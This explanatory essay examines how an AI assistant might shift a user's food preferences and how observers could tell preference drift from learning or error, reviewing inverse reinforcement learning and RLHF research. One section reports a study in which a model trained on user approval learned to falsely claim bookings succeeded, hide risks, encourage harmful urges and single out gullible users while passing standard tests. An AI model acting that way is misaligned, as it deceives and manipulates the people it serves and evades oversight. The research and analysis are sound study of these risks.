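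They also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody will write down an hour from now, it can write one itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the one that somebody would have written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. For Alice, the equivalent would be whatever she would have wanted without the assistant, which is her natural reward evolution. The assistant would have no reason to manipulate her answers, but it would still have to estimate this baseline, which nobody observes.

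### What the conditions take for granted

Neither condition says which reward function is right in which environment. The rule η has to say that, and the agent doesn't learn η from anything. Consider three rules for Alice:

- Her reward function is the one that a Boltzmann-rational person would need in order to order what she would have ordered without the assistant.
- Her reward function is the negative of that one.
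- Her reward function is to maximise the world's supply of cardboard packaging, whatever she does.

A learning process built on any of these rules is uninfluenceable. The cardboard rule ignores evidence altogether, so nothing the assistant does could affect the conclusion. Being uninfluenceable is therefore no sign that a process will find what Alice wants. The conditions stop a system from exploiting gaps in its knowledge of her, but they don't fill those gaps. They presuppose a rule and a prior that already determine which behaviour is evidence about her reward and which reward it supports. An observer who only watches her needs the same kind of normative assumption.

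Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that such processes require "that much be sorted out rigorously in advance", and that designers may have to define even basic terms such as "asking" and "parent". They also think a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a difficulty for an assistant, because Alice will surely want to correct it as it learns.

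Changing rewards make η harder to write. Suppose the assistant suggests lentils for a month, and Alice then says she wants lentils. If the suggestions only helped her discover a dish she would always have liked, her answer is good evidence about an unchanged reward function, and η should use it. If they gave her a new taste, using her answer would let the assistant shape its own goal, unless η already specifies how tastes acquired this way should count. To write η, designers would need to know how to distinguish learning from preference drift when the assistant can cause either.

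### Estimating a recommender's influence in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate the unobserved baseline in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Recommender systems choose the items that a website or app shows to each user. The ideal baseline would be how people's preferences would evolve if people could see and process all available content. No such data can exist, so the researchers used the preferences that people would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

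Random suggestions are a convenient baseline but not a neutral one. If most restaurants in Alice's town sell burgers, random suggestions will mostly be for burgers. In the paper's simulation, the preferences of users with the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from those of users with recommenders that maximised engagement.

The method uses a neural network that takes the items a user has seen and chosen, and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns this into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual choices. To estimate the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items, use the network to predict which one the user will choose, add that choice to her history and repeat.

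The choice model is the Boltzmann formula, adjusted for how common each kind of item is on the list. The adjustment is needed because a system can change what people choose without changing their preferences. If Alice's Δ is −1 and the assistant lists three equally good fast-food meals for every healthy one, she will choose fast food 52% of the time. An observer who ignored the list would conclude that she had become almost indifferent between the two.

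The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. They had deliberately built the environment so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences. The next table shows total engagement over ten steps. Each column evaluates the same choices under a different set of preferences, and all the scores use the simulated users' true preferences.

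| Recommender | By the preferences users came to have | By their initial preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning over the whole period | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| The same, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned over the whole period scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. It scored lowest when judged by either the preferences users started with or those they would have developed with random suggestions. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat but greatly improved its scores on those last two measures.

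With real users, nobody would have the true preferences, so any evaluation would have to rely on the network's estimates. These ranked the recommenders correctly but were sometimes far off. One recommender was trained without the penalty, on users simulated by the network. Its true score was −1.83 under the preferences users would have had with random suggestions. The network's estimate was +1.48, which failed to show that users would have disliked what they were getting under those preferences.

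An appendix considers people who, like Alice, have already used a system for some time. One network infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. No true counterfactuals are available to train either network. The researchers train the second to reproduce what each user actually did, and rely on it to generalize to recommenders the user never had. This is more plausible if the data come from many different recommenders. If everyone had used the same assistant in the same way, the network would have little data from which to learn how a different one would affect them.

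The method estimates how much a system changes preferences, but it doesn't help distinguish preference drift from learning or error. The simulated users are designed to adopt whatever preferences seem convenient given what they expect to see, so all lasting change in them is preference drift. The authors expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the wider world too. They call a known choice model almost a necessity, but admit that even with one, several distributions over preferences could produce the same choices, so it may be impossible to identify the correct one. This caused no trouble in their experiments.

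They suggest that if the choice model is wrong, the network's predictions will be less accurate, as happened with the wrong model they tried. But this check would miss a growing temptation, because a choice model with no temptation term still fits Alice's orders perfectly.

Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which the content people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable, manipulative influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

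### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence people if it was trained on their approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even by 2024 standards. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained the model on this feedback after each round. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, except in some cases where users wanted advice. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four settings they tried.

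In terms of drift, learning and error, the four settings are quite different.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | They believed something false |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | They knew less about the risks, tried it, and enjoyed it at first |
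| Therapy-like conversations about a harmful urge | Encourage the urge | They already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | They already wanted agreement |

In the first two settings, the model affected what users believed, but their values may not have changed. In the last two, it didn't need to change users, only to learn what they already approved of. All four settings produce the same signal, a thumbs up. A system that treated this signal as evidence of what people value would infer that they like a booking assistant that lies to them. We can tell the mechanisms apart only because the researchers designed the users and could see the failed bookings.

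Williams and colleagues measured the simulated users' approval, what the model wrote and, in the advice setting, whether the user then took the harmful action. They did not separately measure beliefs or preferences, and no real people took part. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic and argue only that some minority of real users might give these kinds of feedback.

A small minority of users may be enough to make a model manipulative. In another experiment, 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from such descriptions and encouraged their urges, while behaving normally with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.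 Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Targeted influence is hard to detect by comparing averages. Suppose an assistant raises fast-food orders by 50 percentage points among 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The overall share would rise only from 27% to 28%. With one order per person, researchers would need about 16,000 people who receive suggestions and 16,000 who don't for that difference to reach two standard errors. A smaller study would probably miss the effect, even if the assistant had strongly influenced Alice.

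## Data and assumptions that separate the explanations

Alice's orders alone can't show why they changed. But the competing explanations make different predictions about what she would say, what she would order in other circumstances, and how she would respond to new information. To compare them, we can combine terms from the earlier examples into one formula for the log-odds that she orders fast food:

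e − κ·q·h + b

As before, e is how much more she enjoys eating fast food than the healthy meal, h is what a day of being well is worth to her, κ is her present bias (1 means none), and b is any other temptation. The new term, q, is how likely she thinks fast food is to make her unwell. In this table, every explanation of the third month gives log-odds of +1, or a probability of 73%.

| | e | h | q | κ | b |
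|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She cares less about being well | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She enjoys fast food more | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She thinks fast food is less harmful | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| She has become present-biased | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| She feels a constant temptation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Repeating a question

Asking the same question twice in one session and again in a later one, as Keswani and colleagues did, can rule out constant noise. Suppose Alice picks fast food with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in another. Two answers from a session with probability p differ with probability 2p(1 − p). One answer from each session differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If we subtract the average rate within sessions from the rate between them, what remains is

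(p₁ − p₂)²

Constant noise alone would make answers differ as often within a session as between months. But Alice's answers would differ 39% of the time within a session and 61% of the time between the first month and the third.

The test assumes she answers afresh each time. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it to seem consistent, the rate within sessions falls and a gap appears even though nothing has changed. A mood that lasts for one session also produces a gap, so the observer needs several sessions to see whether the change persists. Even a real gap fits every explanation in the table.

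### Asking what she believes

If Alice says she used to think fast food was certain to make her unwell but now puts the chance at one in three, this supports the learning explanation. If she still thinks it is certain, her tastes or temptations must have changed.

Watching Alice for longer would not replace asking her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users who learn from experience but misperceive some of their results. Suppose Alice enjoys a dish on 80% of evenings but remembers only three-quarters of those evenings as good. She will act exactly like someone with an accurate memory who enjoys it on 60% of evenings. The paper proves that no method using actions alone can reliably tell such people apart, however much data it has.

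Wanting a burger may also lead a person to say that burgers are harmless. An experimenter could pay Alice for accurate predictions of how she will feel the next morning, but this works only for beliefs that can be checked soon.

Even knowing exactly what someone believes may not be enough to determine what she values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour. Those people may not see everything the system did. Suppose Alice's assistant reports that it has ordered "a grain bowl", and she thinks it equally likely that the bowl has a light dressing or a creamy one. The assistant can then learn only the average value of the two bowls from her feedback, say 4. The light and creamy bowls might be worth 4 each, or 7 and 1, or −10 and 18, and an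 assistant that assumed the last pair would always order the creamy bowl.

Let the return function G give the total value of each possible sequence of events. Let B be a matrix with a row for each thing the evaluator might see, listing the probabilities she assigns to what really happened. Her choices depend only on B·G. Adding a function G′ to G therefore leaves her choices unchanged if B·G′ = 0, so even an observer who knows B exactly can't rule out G + G′, as long as some reward function could produce G′. Lang and colleagues call these functions the ambiguity. If the only such function is zero, feedback determines G up to a constant, and they prove that small errors in B then cause only small errors in the inferred G.

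Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of a software-installation task with a simulated evaluator. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced the right behaviour in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the values ambiguous.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs in terms of features, because listing their beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic. Alice might judge a meal by how filling, salty and fresh she believes it to be. Her feedback is the sum of these believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the meals she sees vary in enough independent ways to cover every possible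 combination of features. If she thinks all the fresh meals are also not salty, her feedback can't show whether she cares about freshness or saltiness.

Instead of knowing her exact features, the observer can use a substitute model, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback that fits the true model and is itself free of ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but their paper is purely theoretical. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) estimates beliefs with a learned model of the environment and finds that the accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on the accuracy of those beliefs.

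Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function and no changing internal state. To apply their method to Alice, an observer would have to treat each month separately. The observer would also count her temptation as something she values, because the method assumes she is Boltzmann-rational given her beliefs.

### Correcting a belief

Suppose Alice wrongly thinks that fast food has become less harmful, and the assistant convinces her that it will still make her unwell. Her q rises from 1/3 to 1, so her share of fast food should return to 27%. Under the other explanations, she already knew this, so her share should stay at 73%.

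Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, provide some evidence that changing beliefs can change choices in this way. They consider people comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff edge and a longer, safer one. The short route is better only if the car can drive it without slipping, so a person's choice depends on how capable she thinks the car is. In a study, they used priming to change participants' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities, and the participants' stated preferences changed significantly. Those beliefs were about an AI system, not the participants' own lives, so the study is only indirect evidence about someone like Alice.

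Her response to the correction could mislead an observer in either direction. If she only half trusts it, q might rise to 2/3, and she would order fast food 50% of the time. If she acquired a taste for burgers while she believed they were harmless, her orders might not return to 27% even after she accepts the correction. On the other hand, a warning at dinner time could help her resist temptation without telling her anything new. To check for this, the assistant could sometimes remind her of her health goals without repeating the correction. If the reminder changes her orders as much as the correction does, her beliefs probably weren't the cause.

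The test is also unavailable if her new belief is true, unless the assistant is willing to lie to her.

### Withholding the assistant's influence

The comparison between people with and without suggestions couldn't show what kind of change the assistant caused. Varying the suggestions from evening to evening for the same person can help separate a temporary effect from a lasting one. Suppose a coin toss decides each evening whether Alice gets suggestions. If they work by reaching her when she is hungry, her share of fast food might be 73% on evenings with suggestions and 27% on the others. If months of suggestions have given her a new taste or belief, her share will be 73% on both kinds of evening.

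It would also be 73% on both if the suggestions had never affected her. An observer therefore needs both experiments. A difference between groups of people but not between evenings points to a lasting effect, which could be preference drift or learning. A difference between evenings points to a passing effect, which is often temptation but could be useful information about that evening's menu. Both experiments assume that the people without suggestions aren't affected indirectly, for instance by eating with colleagues who still get them. Both also require withholding suggestions from some people who might need the help.

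### Observing two environments

Different environments can show which outcomes a person values, provided that her reward stays the same. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two Boltzmann-rational people with the same reward function, or for one person in two environments. They start from the formula that gives the reward in terms of a policy π and a value function v. Using the numbers 1 and 2 for the environments, it must give the same reward in both:

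λ·log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ·log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[v₂(s′)]

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Rearranging gives a set of linear equations for each action:

(I − γ₁T₁ₐ)v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂ₐ)v₂ = λ·log π₂(a|·) − λ·log π₁(a|·)

With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns. Stacking the matrices for all the actions gives a single matrix, with the I − γ₁T₁ₐ blocks on the left and the I − γ₂T₂ₐ blocks on the right. Behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns,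 and the rank must be 19 to determine the reward up to a constant.

Now suppose that the reward changed by d(s,a) between the two observations. The right-hand side becomes

λ·log π₂(a|·) − λ·log π₁(a|·) − d(·,a)

and there are 40 more unknowns. Whatever values we choose for v₁ and v₂, some d satisfies the equations, so they no longer determine anything. An observer who assumes that d is zero will usually find that the equations have no solution. As before, this shows that an assumption is wrong but not which one. For some changes the equations still have a solution, and the observer then infers the wrong reward without any warning.

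Alice's two meals illustrate the last case. In the first month, her log-odds are e − h = −1 at home and e = 2 at a resort where the burgers don't make her unwell, so the observer correctly infers that h is 3. But if she visits the resort in the third month, after coming to enjoy fast food more, her log-odds are 4. Combining this with her first month at home, the observer infers that h is 5. The observer greatly overestimates how much Alice cares about her health because her enjoyment of burgers, and nothing else, changed between the two meals.

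Some parts of a reward stay hidden even if it is constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify a person's full reward if the state includes something they can't affect, such as the weather. Alice may love or hate sunny days, but her choices don't reveal which because she can't bring them about. This doesn't matter when the assistant chooses her dinner, but it would if the assistant could control something that she can't, such as which team she works in.

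The condition also depends on knowing the environments well, because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition for approximate estimates. They also show that it helps to assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

### Pooling people

Comparing different people in the same month works only if they want the same things. If Alice stays at home and a colleague with an e of 4 goes to the resort, the observer wrongly infers that h is 5, just as when one person's preferences change. Algorithm 1, the procedure for learning a DR-MDP, has the same weakness because it pools data from everyone in the same cognitive state.

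Pooling can also fail if people plan differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. If the observer has the discount factors wrong, the true reward may not be among those that fit the observed behavior. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies many experts who share one reward. The goal is only a reward that works approximately in new environments, because finite data can't guarantee an exact one.

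### Several tests in one month

An observer who suspects that Alice's reward has changed should compare different situations within the same month. The next table gives her predicted share of fast food in three tests during the third month. The first test assumes that neither kind of error affects orders placed a day ahead. In the second test, she knows that the burger won't make her unwell.

| Explanation | Orders a day ahead | Harmless burger this evening | Convinced that fast food will make her unwell |
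|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about being well | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| She enjoys fast food more | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| She thinks fast food is less harmful | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| She has become present-biased | 27% | 88% | 73% |
| She feels a constant temptation | 27% | 98% | 73% |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results, so together the tests can separate all five. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer has restricted the planner to three specific mistakes. The observer has also assumed that her advance orders show what she really wants. Someone who thought people discover what they want only when the food is in front of them would interpret the same results differently.

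Mixtures of explanations would be harder to separate. Thirty evenings per test would also be too few to distinguish shares of 88% and 98% reliably, since they would mean about 26 burgers and about 29. Even tests of that length would take three months in total, and Alice might change again in that time.

### Learning biases from data

An observer could try to learn the planner from data instead of listing possible biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who blamed impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, when in fact the student underestimated the work.

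Some methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify her reward, because negating both the planner and the reward still reproduces everything she does. The methods therefore also assume either that she is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how she plans.

They tested both on simulated agents in randomly generated grids. The agents were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 examples of behaviour. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

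| What the observer assumes or learns | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming that people are roughly competent. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but that the neural network planned imprecisely. With an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second method, but the full results list that figure under a different training procedure.) They say that the loss from imprecise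 planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. This holds for the agents without noise, but the exact algorithm did very badly with some of the noisy agents and averaged only 71.9% overall.

In Alice's case, the difficult assumption is that her planning stays the same. If an observer learns her planner in the first month and applies it in the third, growing temptation will look like preference drift. To avoid this, the observer would need tasks with known rewards in both months. Rawat and Rust give an example from sport, where we can assume that a server wants to win the game and use this to infer the server's beliefs. But people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, as Shah and colleagues say, so watching Alice play tennis is unlikely to reveal how well she resists burgers.

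Later work has mostly added structure. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a known bias can make rewards easier to infer. In one example, a rational person avoids a hole whichever reward she prefers on the other side, but an optimist risks it and heads for the reward she values more, so only the optimist's choice reveals her preference. *More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes that an assistant infer a user's memory limits and track her resulting beliefs, instead of just assuming that she is irrational. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers players' rewards and how reliably they choose, but it represents rationality as a single number, and exact recovery requires knowing the overall scale of the rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed reliability of each response. Earlier methods gave less weight to every answer to a question that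 tends to trigger a bias, including answers from people who had avoided it.

### Reasons and decision processes

The reasons people give for their choices could in principle separate all the explanations. Alice might say that she has stopped worrying about her health, that she read a reassuring article, or that she can't help herself. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to rate and rank the patient features and describe how they had decided. Their reports differed from the models fitted to their choices. Either the reports or the models might have been wrong, so an observer must decide which to trust.

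Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person does, including the reasons she gives for her choices, so treating those reasons as sincere and accurate is another normative assumption. It is usually a sensible assumption, but it is less safe if the assistant has spent months giving Alice reasons to order burgers.

An observer might instead look at how she decides. If an app shows that she opened the calorie information before ordering, the observer can rule out that she didn't notice it. If she didn't open it, the observer still can't tell fatigue from a change in what she cares about.

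Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

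We can't tell from her call which explanation is right, but we might be able to tell from her decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who read the programs would say that the first player wants money and the second wants Bob.

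This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A variable labelled as the chance of winning might represent something else, and a human brain has no labels. Inspection provides evidence that behaviour doesn't, but somebody would still have to decide which activity in Alice's brain represents what she values and which represents a craving that interferes with it.

| Remedy | What it can rule out | What it assumes | How it can fail |
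|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Constant noise | She answers afresh each time | Memory or a passing mood looks like change |
| Asking about beliefs | Learning, if her beliefs haven't changed | Her reports are honest and accurate | She adjusts her beliefs to justify her choice |
| Correcting a belief | Drift and error, if her choice reverts | The correction changes only her belief | She distrusts it, or it works as a reminder |
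| Withholding influence | The assistant as the cause | Suggestions don't affect the comparison group or evenings | Lasting effects carry over from one evening to the next |
| Several environments | Wrong accounts of what she values | A known planner and a constant reward | Her reward changes between observations |
| Pooling people | Chance variation in one person's record | Everyone wants the same things | Differences between people look like preferences |
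| Tasks with known rewards | Wrong accounts of how she plans | She plans the same way in other tasks | Her biases differ between tasks |
| Asking for reasons | Any explanation she sincerely rejects | She knows why she changed | She rationalises or repeats what she has heard |
| Inspecting the decision process | Explanations that don't match how she decided | We can interpret what we find | The labels are missing or misleading |

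### Everyday judgement

People tell drift, learning and error apart every day, so the difficulty may seem exaggerated. If Alice orders a burger after a terrible day at work and complains about it the next morning, her friends will call it a lapse, but if she happily orders burgers for a year, they will say her tastes have changed.

Her friends have more to go on than a list of orders, because they hear her reasons, see her expression and know her history. But they also assume that people who complain about a choice usually regret it, that a bad day weakens self-control, and that hardly anyone wants to be ill. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share, so her friends aren't relying on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in practice we could tell what the poker player wanted by watching her in a game where she knew Bob's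 cards. But we would be relying on a great many normative assumptions to interpret what we saw.

Everyday judgements can be right and useful even though they rely on shared assumptions. Designers could build the same assumptions into an assistant, perhaps by training it on people's judgements about which changes are lapses. The assistant would then learn what people would say about Alice, but people could all agree about her and still be wrong, because they could share a mistaken assumption.

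Asking people to judge themselves doesn't fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Everyday judgement is probably most reliable in familiar situations where the person being judged can correct a mistake. Alice will soon correct a friend who wrongly calls her new taste a lapse. We have less experience of judging someone whose assistant has influenced her every day for months.

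### Acting when several explanations survive

Alice's assistant has to act before anyone has run all these tests. Suppose two explanations remain, that she enjoys fast food more and that she feels a constant temptation. Under the first, a burger gives her 1 more unit of reward than the healthy meal, and under the second it gives her 1 less. Choosing either meal could lead to a regret of 1, while tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 0.5 under both explanations. This is the lowest that Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound allows when two reward functions are exact opposites.

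Alice enjoys fast food and values her health under both explanations, so they are not exact opposites. Suppose a smaller burger gives her half the enjoyment and has a 40% chance of making her unwell. If she enjoys fast food more, the smaller burger is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the full burger. If she is tempted, it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, which is 0.2 less than the healthy meal. If the assistant chooses the smaller burger, its choice is therefore at most 0.2 worse than the best option under either explanation.

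The compromise is always wrong by 0.2, which adds up to 6 over thirty evenings. Like the ParetoUD objective, a compromise is useful only if the list of explanations is short.

Asking Alice could be better. If a question annoys her by 0.1 and she always answers correctly, the assistant loses only 0.1. If one answer in ten is wrong, it loses another 0.1 on average and does no better than with the smaller burger. Asking once a month would annoy her less, but a wrong answer would then affect every dinner until the next question.

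The timing of the question also matters. Temptation may affect her answer if the assistant asks when she is hungry, while asking in the morning gives priority to what she wants when food is far away. The wording can influence her too, since "Do you still care about your health?" invites a different answer from "Would you like your usual burger?"

Lang and colleagues suggest two related approaches for systems that learn from feedback: developing methods that act conservatively when several reward functions fit the feedback, and combining easy evaluations, in which people see only part of what happened, with a smaller number of more demanding ones in which they see everything. For Alice, a more demanding evaluation might be an occasional long conversation with a dietitian who knows her well.

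When a mistake would be hard to undo, the assistant can wait. One burger does little harm, so the assistant might order one tonight but delay signing Alice up for a year of discounted burger deliveries. After a month, a passing temptation may have gone, and she will have lost only a month's discount. But a temptation can last longer than any reasonable delay, and some opportunities don't come back. Delay can also favor the earlier Alice over the later one. If she asks the assistant to delete her original instruction and it waits, the instruction stays in effect.
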